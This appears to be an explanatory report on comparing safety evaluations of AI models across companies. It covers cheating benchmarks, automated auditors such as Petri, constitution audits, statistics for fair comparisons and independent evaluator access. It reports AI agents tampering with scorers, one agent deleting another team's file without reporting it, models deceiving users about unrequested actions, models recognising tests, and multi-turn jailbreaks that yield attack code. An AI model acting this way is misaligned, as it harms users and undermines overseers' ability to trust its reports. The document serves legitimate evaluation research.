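Independent testers can cover more companies. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, publishes results from 17 safety tests and keeps the test questions private so that they stay out of training data. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them or crossing a boundary they should respect.

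Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the design, which has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments. Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
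|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan tested 20 models, and the seven with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be luck. The gaps near the top are less certain, because each rate is an average over only 25 scenarios. A model that cheated in only one scenario, but did so every time, would have a rate of 4%, nearly as high as Fable's. A different choice of scenarios could therefore put Fable ahead of Astra.

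Google concluded in its model card for Gemini 3.8 Flash that the model was about as safe as 3.7 Flash. Gray Swan's result doesn't contradict this, because Google's content-safety tests count answers that break its policies on subjects such as hate speech, whereas Gray Swan counted improper shortcuts in everyday work. A model can refuse every request for hateful text and still delete a colleague's files to finish a job. It can also be no worse than its predecessor and still come last among 20 models. Gray Swan's figure would be more useful for choosing an agent to work unsupervised, while Google's might be more useful for choosing a chatbot for a public website.

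Other testers have measured cheating and found very different rates. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks for the security company Dreadnode and found that 37.1% of successful attempts involved cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, had found cheating in only 0.3% of its logs from a cybersecurity benchmark called Cybench. The Dreadnode figure is a share of successful attempts only, but that can't explain so large a gap. In the Dreadnode experiment, cheating fell from 33.0% of all attempts to 8.5% when the prompt listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, but four models cheated more after a warning. A ranking of models made with one prompt may therefore not hold with another.

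The UK AI Security Institute has also compared how often different companies' models cheat on cybersecurity tests. It used an AI monitor to read each model's reasoning and actions, and it describes the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. As in OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Sol, the monitor may miss more cases for some models than for others.

### Grading against a reference model

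MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, describes its chatbot safety test, AILuminate, in *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. MLCommons counts how many of a chatbot's answers break a written standard and gives the chatbot one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. Most grades depend on a comparison with a "reference model", which is a composite of two real models rather than a single rival. MLCommons picks the two safest models on the test from those with downloadable weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters.

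When AILuminate launched, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that the benchmark's top grade, Excellent, required at least 99.9% safe answers, regardless of how the reference model performed. A chatbot was rated Poor if it gave harmful answers at least three times as often as the reference model.

Suppose the reference model breaks the standard on 1% of prompts, so that a rate of 3% or more counts as Poor, the lowest grade. A chatbot with a rate of 2% gets a higher grade. If MLCommons later builds a new reference from better models, and its rate is 0.5%, the threshold for Poor drops to 1.5% and the same chatbot is graded Poor even though it hasn't changed.

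This baseline changes over time, as a predecessor baseline does, but the developer being graded usually has no influence over it. It gets harder to match as small open models improve. MLCommons allows comparisons only between results from the same version of the test in the same language, which prevents people from mistaking a change in the baseline for a change in a chatbot.

"Good" means about as safe as the best small open models. That is a useful minimum, but it may be a modest achievement for a company with far more money and staff than those models' developers. The fixed 99.9% standard is a better guide for a buyer who needs a very low rate of harmful answers.

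### Petri, an automated auditor

Anthropic's testing tool Petri can run on models from any developer. A researcher briefly describes a situation, such as an agent finding evidence of wrongdoing at its company. An "auditor" model then plays the user, simulates the results of any software the tested model tries to use, and adapts to what that model does. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Finally, a judge model scores the transcript for problems such as deception and sycophancy.

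Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 with results for 14 models in 111 situations. Its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Anthropic cautioned that precise comparisons were difficult because Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about whether it was being tested.

The next version, described in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), made the comparison less dependent on Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each audited every model in 181 situations. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 each judged the resulting 362 transcripts per model, giving 1,086 sets of scores for each. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were roughly tied for the best overall results. Grok 4 deceived users unusually often, typically by doing something nobody had asked for and then misdescribing it. GPT models were the least likely to take drastic action on their own initiative.

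Using three judges reduces the effect of any judge's preference for models from its own family, although none of the judges was from Grok's family. A harder problem is that models from different companies differ in how often they suspect a test. Gemini 3 Pro said it might be in a test much less often than recent Claude models did, so some of Claude's lead over Gemini could come from recognising the test. Anthropic rewrote situations and filtered out implausible ones, which together cut remarks about being tested by a median of 47% among Claude models.

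Petri's simulations are still not very realistic, at least for programming. In a later project, Anthropic showed a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from a Petri audit and one from real use of its coding agent. The judge picked the audit as more realistic in only 4.6% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. Giving the auditor real code and real system prompts raised the figure to 32.8%.

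Anthropic warns that Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many of the test situations invite bad behaviour. But even the models' ranking can depend on the tool. *ANCHOR* (2026) introduces a rival auditor trained specifically to elicit harm. It works with real coding agents taking real actions, whereas Petri simulates the results. On a scale of harm and risk where higher is worse, models scored between 13 and 56 with Petri and between 72.3 and 82.8 with ANCHOR. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best Petri score, 13.0, but scored 82.1 with ANCHOR, close to the worst.

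The ANCHOR team has an interest in showing that its tool finds more than Petri, but it did try to improve Petri by giving it ANCHOR's tasks and a stronger auditor. Haiku's score barely changed. The two tools may measure different things. Petri's score for Haiku reflects how the model handles moderately skilled probing, while ANCHOR's shows that a specially trained attacker can get harmful actions from almost any of these models.

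Petri, the best-known tool for comparing labs' models, no longer depends only on Anthropic, which is one of those labs. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current tool as a collaboration between Meridian Labs and a team at the UK AI Security Institute.

### What an independent audit found beside the system cards

An independent audit used Petri to check how well models follow Claude's constitution, then compared its findings with the companies' system cards. The researchers split the constitution into 205 testable rules. For each rule, they used Petri to try to make seven models break it, in conversations of up to 30 turns.

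The audit found faults that the cards had missed. According to Anthropic's card, Claude Opus 4.5 refused all 150 malicious coding requests in one test. But Petri got the model to write about 600 lines of working attack code for industrial control systems by presenting the work as training material for security staff. Both results can be right, because a model that refuses a blunt request may comply when the request comes with a plausible story built up over several messages.

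The cards also reported faults in the models that the audit had missed. Petri found no case of Claude Opus 4.6 breaking the constitution's absolute prohibitions, but Anthropic's card described the model recognising that a chemical product was fentanyl and still giving detailed guidance on making it. Developers can run specialised tests of dangerous knowledge and examine a model's internal workings in ways that a general-purpose auditor can't.

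In one case, the researchers may have overstated the disagreement. Anthropic reported in its card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 that hallucination was improving. The researchers tested the model with a second tool, SURF, which searches for single prompts that reliably trigger a fault. Of the 106 violations SURF confirmed in Sonnet 4.6, 72% were fabricated claims, which the researchers counted as a direct conflict with the card. But SURF is designed to concentrate on whatever fault is easiest to trigger, so the 72% reflects which fault dominated its search, and we can't infer from it how often Sonnet 4.6 makes things up in ordinary use or whether an earlier model did so more often.

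### Whose rules, and with which settings?

Companies disagree about what a model should do, and which model does better can depend on whose rules are used. The same researchers repeated their audit using OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models. The table shows how often the audit confirmed a violation.

| Model | Claude's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
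| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.4% | 6.1% |

Claude did best on Anthropic's rules and GPT-5.2 did best on OpenAI's. The researchers used a different auditor model for each company's rules, so scores can be compared within a column but not between columns. With about 200 conversations per model, the 13-point gap on Anthropic's rules is too large to be chance, but the 2-point gap on OpenAI's could be.

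The researchers attributed three of Sonnet 4.6's 11 violations of OpenAI's rules to differences between those rules and the constitution. In one case, a user asked Sonnet 4.6 whether it had private instructions about refunds, and the model described them. The researchers judged that this fitted the constitution's emphasis on honesty but broke OpenAI's rule about keeping such instructions confidential. Without those three violations, Sonnet 4.6's rate would have been about 4%, close to GPT-5.2's.

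A model's settings can also affect how it ranks. GPT-5.2's 3.6% came from medium reasoning effort, and at low effort its rate on the same rules was 7.1%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate lies between the two, so the setting determines which model ranks higher, though these gaps too are small enough to be chance. Cisco found a much larger difference between settings when it attacked 15 models over several messages. With reasoning turned on and everything else the same, the share of successful attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast was almost 45 percentage points lower.

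Cisco's results also depended on how persistent the attacker was:

| Model | Success with one message | Success with several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |

With single messages, the two models look almost equally safe. With several, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded more than twice as often.

Identical settings are sometimes unfair or impossible. OpenAI's models accept a separate "developer message", which ranks above a user's requests, and Claude had no equivalent in 2025. When OpenAI tested whether models acting as maths tutors would avoid giving away answers, it left this message out so that the conditions matched. With the message included, GPT-4.1's score rose to above 0.75 out of 1, and o3's to more than 0.98. The matched test is better for comparing how the models handle the same input, but a company building a tutoring product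 would use the developer message and so needs the scores that include it.

### Filters, updates and access

Testers outside a company usually can't switch off its filters. Suppose company A's model breaks policy on 10% of prompts, but a filter blocks 90% of those answers, while company B's model breaks policy on 3% and has no filter. An outsider would measure 1% for A and 3% for B, and would wrongly conclude that A's model has the better safety training, although A's product is safer for its users. OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed some safeguards for each other in 2025, but ordinary customers don't get that access.

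A competitor can also change its model without changing the name. A lab can keep copies of its own old models, but not of a competitor's model that runs only on the competitor's computers. Anyone can keep an exact copy of a model with downloadable weights, so these models make steadier external baselines, even when they are less safe or less capable than the leading closed models.

Access to a closed model also depends on its owner's terms. If a contract lets the model's owner withdraw access or see the results before publication, the tester has a reason to avoid displeasing the owner. A published comparison should therefore state how the tester got access and on what conditions.

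Many outside testers have a commercial interest in their results. Cisco and Gray Swan are both in the security business, and alarming results help them sell protection, while developers benefit from reassuring ones. This doesn't make the testers' figures wrong, and Gray Swan's best scores are hardly alarming. But readers should check a security company's method as carefully as a developer's, with more attention to whether the attacks were realistic.

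Some outside testers, like SecureBio, use the developer's own earlier models as the baseline. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and found that it solved 63% of the easy challenges in one set, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is independent evidence of a large increase in a dangerous ability, but it doesn't show whether other companies' models can do the same.

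### Choosing which rival to beat

Developers can make a new model look safe by comparing it with a less safe rival as easily as with a less safe predecessor. On Gray Swan's test, SpaceXAI could truthfully say that Grok 4.7 cheats less than Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, although Grok cheated in half of its runs.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its main table compared the model with Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. Astra led on most of the dozens of tests. The exact version of each model matters in such a table. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are configurations of the same underlying model, so "Claude 5.1" could mean either. If the safeguards in one configuration stop it from attempting a hacking task, its score will understate what the underlying model can do. A buyer who can get only Fable needs Fable's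 score, while a government estimating the most dangerous abilities of any existing model needs the score of the less restricted version. A table that mixed the two versions would have to label each row to be useful to either reader.

### Why a rival's model can't identify the better method

Even a perfectly fair comparison between two companies' models can't show whose safety training works better, because the models have even less in common than one lab's old and new models do. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute concluded from its own comparison that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially affect how much a model cheats, and that general ability is not the only cause. That gives labs a reason to study their methods, but a ranking of finished models doesn't show which technique to copy. In Gray Swan's figures, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated about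 an eighth as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the figures don't show why, even though both models came from the same company.

In OpenAI's exercise with Anthropic, comparing different models gave clearer support for reasoning as a safety method than comparing one model with itself. OpenAI wrote that reasoning models generally did best across the tests, and saw this as support for reasoning in safety as well as in ability. o3 was much harder to trick than GPT-4o, but those two models differ in more than whether they reason. OpenAI could better isolate the effect of reasoning by running the same Claude model with reasoning on and off. Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on in the scheming tasks, as did the Claude models in one of the jailbreak tests. OpenAI's summary of the scheming results was that reasoning models were not consistently better or worse.

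The audit of Claude's constitution had the same difficulty. The researchers understood that Anthropic had begun special training on the constitution with Claude Opus 4.5. The violation rate fell from 15.0% for Sonnet 4 to 7.3% for Sonnet 4.5, neither of which had that training, and then to 4.4% for Opus 4.5. The first drop, 7.7 points, exceeds its margin of error of about 6 points. The second, 2.9 points, is smaller than its margin of about 4.5, so it could be chance. GPT-5.2's rate of 15.0% doesn't show whether the special training worked, because OpenAI never meant its model to follow Anthropic's constitution. The researchers did not take their results as significant evidence for the special training, because a generally well-run training process could explain them.

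To learn about a rival's method, a lab has to apply that method to its own starting model. OpenAI could do something close to this with the FLAN and T0 instruction collections in 2022 because other researchers had published them. A company that publishes only its model's rules, or a general description of its training, leaves out the examples, rewards and settings that another lab would need to repeat the work. If that lab guesses at them and gets a poor result, it won't know whether the method or its guesses caused it.

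## How to run a fair comparison

In the earlier example, a lab's current product has a violation rate of 4%. Its next model, which replaces RLHF with a new safety method and also starts from a better pretrained network, has a rate of 2%. To find out how much the method contributed, the lab has to train extra models, but it should make several decisions first.

### State the claim before training anything

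The lab first writes down a claim that could turn out to be false: "From the same starting model, the new method gives a lower violation rate than the old one, and raises unjustified refusals by no more than 1 percentage point." The wording determines which models the lab has to train, in this case one with each method from the same starting model. If the lab wanted to claim only that its new product is safer than its current one, it would need to test only those two products.

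In a fair comparison, the lab decides which result would make it drop its claim. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) looked for such conditions in the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found none, although these were among the most detailed reports at the time.

The lab then files the claim, the tests, the main measure and the planned analysis with an outside organisation that records the date. This pre-registration stops the lab from running 20 tests and deciding afterwards which one mattered. The lab can still run unplanned analyses, as long as it labels them as such. If it also compares every pair among five models, it has ten comparisons to correct for. *evalci* (2026) introduces a software library that corrects across all the pairs, including any the user might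 prefer not to report.

### Train both methods from one starting model

Next, the lab trains copies of the new starting model with each method, using the same computing power, number of tuning trials and amount of data for both. If one method uses human labels and the other uses much cheaper AI labels, the lab can match either the number of labels, to test which kind is better, or the spending, to test which is better value. It should choose before it starts, because the two comparisons could have different winners.

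The people who know the old method best should tune it. They and the team tuning the new method should use development tests and leave the final tests alone. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, makes a similar separation by reporting safety scores on the tests its developers had used during training and on four others.

A fair comparison needs several training runs per method, because two runs of the same method with different random seeds produce slightly different models. Comparing one run of each can show which model is safer, but it shows little about which method is. Suppose violation rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference between the methods, the lab needs about seven runs of each, even if it tests every model on a million prompts.

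If the lab trains both the old and the new starting model with each method, its earlier RLHF and the new safety training (a two-by-two design), it can see whether the method's effect depends on the starting model.

### Add an open recipe and some rivals

The new method might beat the lab's earlier RLHF only because that RLHF was poor. The lab can check this by also comparing the new method with an outside recipe that it can reproduce. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes models, used OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and the Apertus models partly because their training data are known and their developers released checkpoints after each stage of post-training. Tülu 3, an earlier post-training recipe from the Allen Institute, is another candidate.

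The lab can use an open recipe in two ways. It can apply the recipe to its own starting model. This gives the most relevant result, but outsiders can't repeat the experiment without that model. Or it can apply its new method to the pretrained Olmo 3 and compare the result with the Olmo team's finished version. Anyone could repeat that if the lab published its method, but the result would be about a model with 7 or 32 billion parameters, probably much smaller than the lab's own. In both cases, the open recipe should get as many tuning trials as the lab's own methods, because its published settings may not suit the new tests or the new starting model.

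*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes an experiment of the second kind. The researchers trained several starting checkpoints, including Olmo 3, on the same multilingual safety data and gave a 95% confidence interval for each result. The training software also varied. A stricter comparison would keep it the same, because a fault in one program could weaken one side. The researchers noticed that almost all the short requests in their safety data were paired with refusals, so they added harmless short requests. Without these, a model might learn to refuse any short request, and it would get a better score for doing so on a test that counted only violations.

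Finally, the lab tests a few released models from other companies. These show where its new model stands, but not why.

### Write tests that favour neither model

People who trained neither model should write the final prompts, and neither training team should ever see them. If ordinary prompts produce too few violations, the lab can use models outside the comparison to find harder prompts. Or it can run both models on the same large pool of prompts, keep every prompt that either model fails, and run both again on those. It shouldn't take the same number of failures from each model, say 500, because that would hide any difference in how often they fail.

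A test also has to be able to show a difference between the models. On a multiple-choice test of virology skills, OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. Reed and colleagues recount that SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, which requires finding all the correct answers instead of just one. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A high score on this test is a warning sign, so the easier version had failed to show an increase in a dangerous ability.

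The graders see the answers in random order without the models' names. At least two should grade each answer, and if they are AI models, they should come from different families. The lab then reports how often they agree, but a simple percentage can be misleading when violations are rare. Two graders who each flag a random 2% of answers will agree 96% of the time:

0.02² + 0.98² ≈ 0.96

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be. If the graders agree on 98% of answers, kappa is only about 0.5:

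(0.98 − 0.96) / (1 − 0.96) = 0.5

Human reviewers should also read a random sample of each model's answers that the graders passed, to check whether the graders miss more of one model's violations than the other's.

The comparison procedure also needs to be checked. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model as if they came from different models. If the lab's procedure finds significant differences in much more than 5% of such comparisons, it is flawed.

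### How many prompts the lab needs

The number depends on the difference the lab wants to detect. Researchers commonly ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists, at the 5% significance level. If the two violation rates are p₁ and p₂, and each model gets its own independent prompts, the number of prompts per model is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

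The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power.

| Violation rates to tell apart | Prompts per model |
|---|---|
| 4% and 2% | 1,100 |
| 2.5% and 2% | 13,800 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 5% and 4.9% | 740,000 |

About 1,100 prompts would be enough to compare the lab's two products, which have rates of 4% and 2%. But if the old method on the new starting model gives 2.5%, the lab needs about 12 times as many prompts to detect the new method's contribution, which is only the drop from 2.5% to 2%.

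Showing that refusals did *not* rise also requires a large test. If both models wrongly refuse 3% of harmless requests, the lab needs about 4,600 harmless prompts per model for an 80% chance of ruling out a 1-point rise. With 200 prompts, it would probably find no significant difference even if refusals had risen by a point.

Testing a model against a fixed limit can take fewer prompts than comparing it with an earlier model. If a model has no violations on 600 independent prompts, the lab can be 95% confident that the model's violation rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.5%.

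#### Using the same prompts for both models

Giving both models the same prompts reduces the number needed, because some prompts are hard for any model. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference between the two models' scores on each prompt, then working out the uncertainty from those differences. The variance of the average difference is

[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n

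where the covariance, Cov(A, B), is larger the more the models fail on the same prompts. If the two models' scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance, and so halves the number of prompts. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but this seems to be a slip, since the formula gives a half.)

Suppose the old model violates policy on 1% of prompts and the new model on 0.5%, and the old model also fails on four fifths of the prompts the new one fails. Then the old model alone fails on 0.6% of prompts, and the new model alone on 0.1%. To detect the difference, the lab needs about 2,200 prompts if it tests both models on the same ones, compared with about 4,700 per model if it uses separate sets.

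#### When prompts come in groups

Prompts that resemble each other have the opposite effect. A lab might write one forbidden request and disguise it in 20 ways, but a model that refuses one version will probably refuse many of the others. If each group has m prompts, and scores within a group have a correlation of r, the lab needs more prompts by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

With 20 versions of each request and a correlation of 0.3 between them, a lab needs 6.7 times as many prompts as it would if they were all independent. To tell a 1% rate from a 0.5% rate without pairing, it would need about 31,000 prompts per model, made from about 1,600 different requests. OpenAI disguised 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways each, producing roughly 1,200 prompts. With the same correlation, these would give as much information as about 180 independent prompts.

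Miller evaluated Anthropic's models on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the grouping of questions by passage made the standard error about three times as large, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. Asking each question repeatedly reduces the variance of the score, but only up to a point. For example, if a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, taking two answers to each cuts the variance by a third, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

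These corrections can change the result. In one of Miller's invented examples, a model loses two of three tests by about 3 points each and wins the third by 2.5 points, but only the win is statistically significant. One loss is on a test with just 164 questions, and the other is on a test with 250 questions that each appear in ten languages.

Understated standard errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding that typical test procedures for language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If a standard error is 50% too small, a lab would need four times as many prompts to get the precision it thinks it has.

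### Publish the rates, including the unflattering ones

Here is what the lab might publish after running 14,000 harmful prompts and 14,000 harmless ones through each model. All the figures are invented.

| Model | Violation rate | Unjustified refusals | General ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current product | 4.0% ± 0.3 | 3.0% ± 0.3 | 70 |
| New starting model, old method | 2.5% ± 0.3 | 3.1% ± 0.3 | 78 |
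| New starting model, new method | 2.0% ± 0.2 | 3.3% ± 0.3 | 78 |
| New starting model, open recipe | 3.2% ± 0.3 | 4.0% ± 0.3 | 77 |
| A rival's product | 1.0% ± 0.2 | 9.0% ± 0.5 | 80 |

The new method lowered violations by 0.5 points, with an unpaired margin of error of about 0.35. Unjustified refusals rose by 0.2 points, and the data rule out a rise of more than about 0.6, so the lab supported the claim it registered. But three quarters of the improvement over the current product came from the new starting model. The rival breaks policy half as often but refuses harmless requests nearly three times as often, so a buyer might reasonably prefer either. The margins account only for the choice of prompts, and including variation between training runs would widen them.

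Readers also need a reference point outside the lab's own models to interpret the scores. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on tests of biological and chemical knowledge only with those of earlier Gemini models, and showed a modest improvement. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

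Whenever the lab changes the test, it should rerun all its old models, so it needs to keep their weights, system prompts and settings. It may have to change the settings too. The Olmo 3 team found that its reasoning models quickly broke down at the low temperature (a setting for how randomly a model picks its words) used to test OLMo 2. Keeping that setting would have made the new models look worse than they were. In such cases, the lab should run the old models at the new setting and publish both sets of results.

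The lab publishes every test it registered, including those the new method lost, and explains any it dropped. It also says which version of the model it tested. In a November 2025 comparison of eight developers, the Future of Life Institute listed only Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai as having run their final safety tests on the version they released.

### What STREAM covers

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of dangerous abilities, and draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The lab could adapt these criteria for its own report. It should give the number of test questions, the exact model version, the active safeguards, the uncertainty of the scores and the results of any ablations. If people graded the answers, the lab should report whether they knew whose answers they were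 reading and how well they agreed. It should also report whether it set its thresholds before running the test.

The first version of STREAM covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to other areas. It measures how well a test is reported, not how well the test is designed, so a developer could get full marks for describing a bad test in full detail. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. To use it for a comparison of training methods, the lab would have to add its own items, such as the number of tuning trials for each method.

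The standard handles secrecy well. A developer can leave out dangerous or confidential details without losing marks if it shows them to an independent organisation, which then confirms the relevant points in the report.

### Who could check the work

To check a claim about a training method, an outsider would need the starting model, all the trained models, a record of every tuning run and the results of every test. Few outsiders have had close to this much access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outside testers often got only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. With that, they could measure the model's violation rate but not find out whether the lab had tuned its baseline properly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks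 designed to withstand deception by the company. It concludes that even the best current assessments lack features that are standard in other industries, such as auditors who draw extensively on non-public information.

Independent evaluators' access improved in autumn 2026. In September, more than 100 researchers and other signatories backed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls on all leading AI companies to let independent evaluators work inside them. Under its conditions, evaluators should control what they publish, do no other significant business with the company, and take no payment that depends on their findings.

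Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a pilot. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining questions including whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their own alignment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's access as limited in scope, but OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo explain those limits publicly.

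Transluce's project is the most relevant to comparisons between models. For six weeks, its staff will work at OpenAI's offices and review how well the company's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for rewards. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the review covers the scope and quality of the tests OpenAI runs on its models after post-training. The review could reveal whether a test favours newer models, though it isn't the same as checking how OpenAI trained a baseline. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive.

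Government institutes have no commercial interest in the result, but their access to models depends on politics. In October, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute before release, and had since dropped the request. The US equivalent, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the Commerce Department. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence.

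The White House also has a voluntary testing framework, but *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a test of hacking ability, which is separate from whether safety training works. In September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the government had not published the framework.

### What it costs

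Retraining is the largest expense. Giving the old method 20 tuning trials and seven final runs adds 27 runs. At Lambert's estimate of 10,000 to 100,000 processor-hours a run, and an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour, those runs would cost about $540,000 to $5.4 million. A leading lab could afford this for a method it plans to use for years, but a university group probably couldn't.

Release schedules are a more serious obstacle. Google released three Flash models in six weeks, and a lab working at that pace couldn't retrain and retune an old method for every release. It can run the full comparison when it adopts a new method and again when it moves to a very different starting model. For releases in between, it can compare each model with its predecessor and with fixed limits, as long as it doesn't attribute any gains to the method.

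Labs have reasons for secrecy, since details of their training could help competitors and their hardest prompts could help attackers. But disclosing the number of tuning trials reveals little about how a method works. For more sensitive details, a lab can rely on an outside evaluator, as STREAM allows. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that security concerns should not hinder safety-critical evaluations.

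### A cheaper version with smaller models

A lab that can't afford all this can run the comparison on smaller models. Training a model a hundredth of the size on the same data costs very roughly a hundredth as much, so the lab could afford equal tuning and several seeds for each method. It should use at least three sizes. If the new method removes 30% of violations in the smallest model, 20% in the middle one and 10% in the largest, the lab has little reason to expect a benefit in a product model many times larger.

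Tests on small models can't show how the method interacts with abilities those models lack, such as the reasoning that deliberative alignment relies on. A small model may also be less likely to recognise a test, so the lab wouldn't learn whether the new method reduces misconduct or only teaches a capable model to behave when it suspects it is being tested.

One full-size run of the old method, using settings chosen on the small models, would recover some of what is lost. The old method would probably still be undertuned, so a win for the new method would be open to doubt. If the old method matched or beat the new one anyway, the lab would have good reason to keep the old one.
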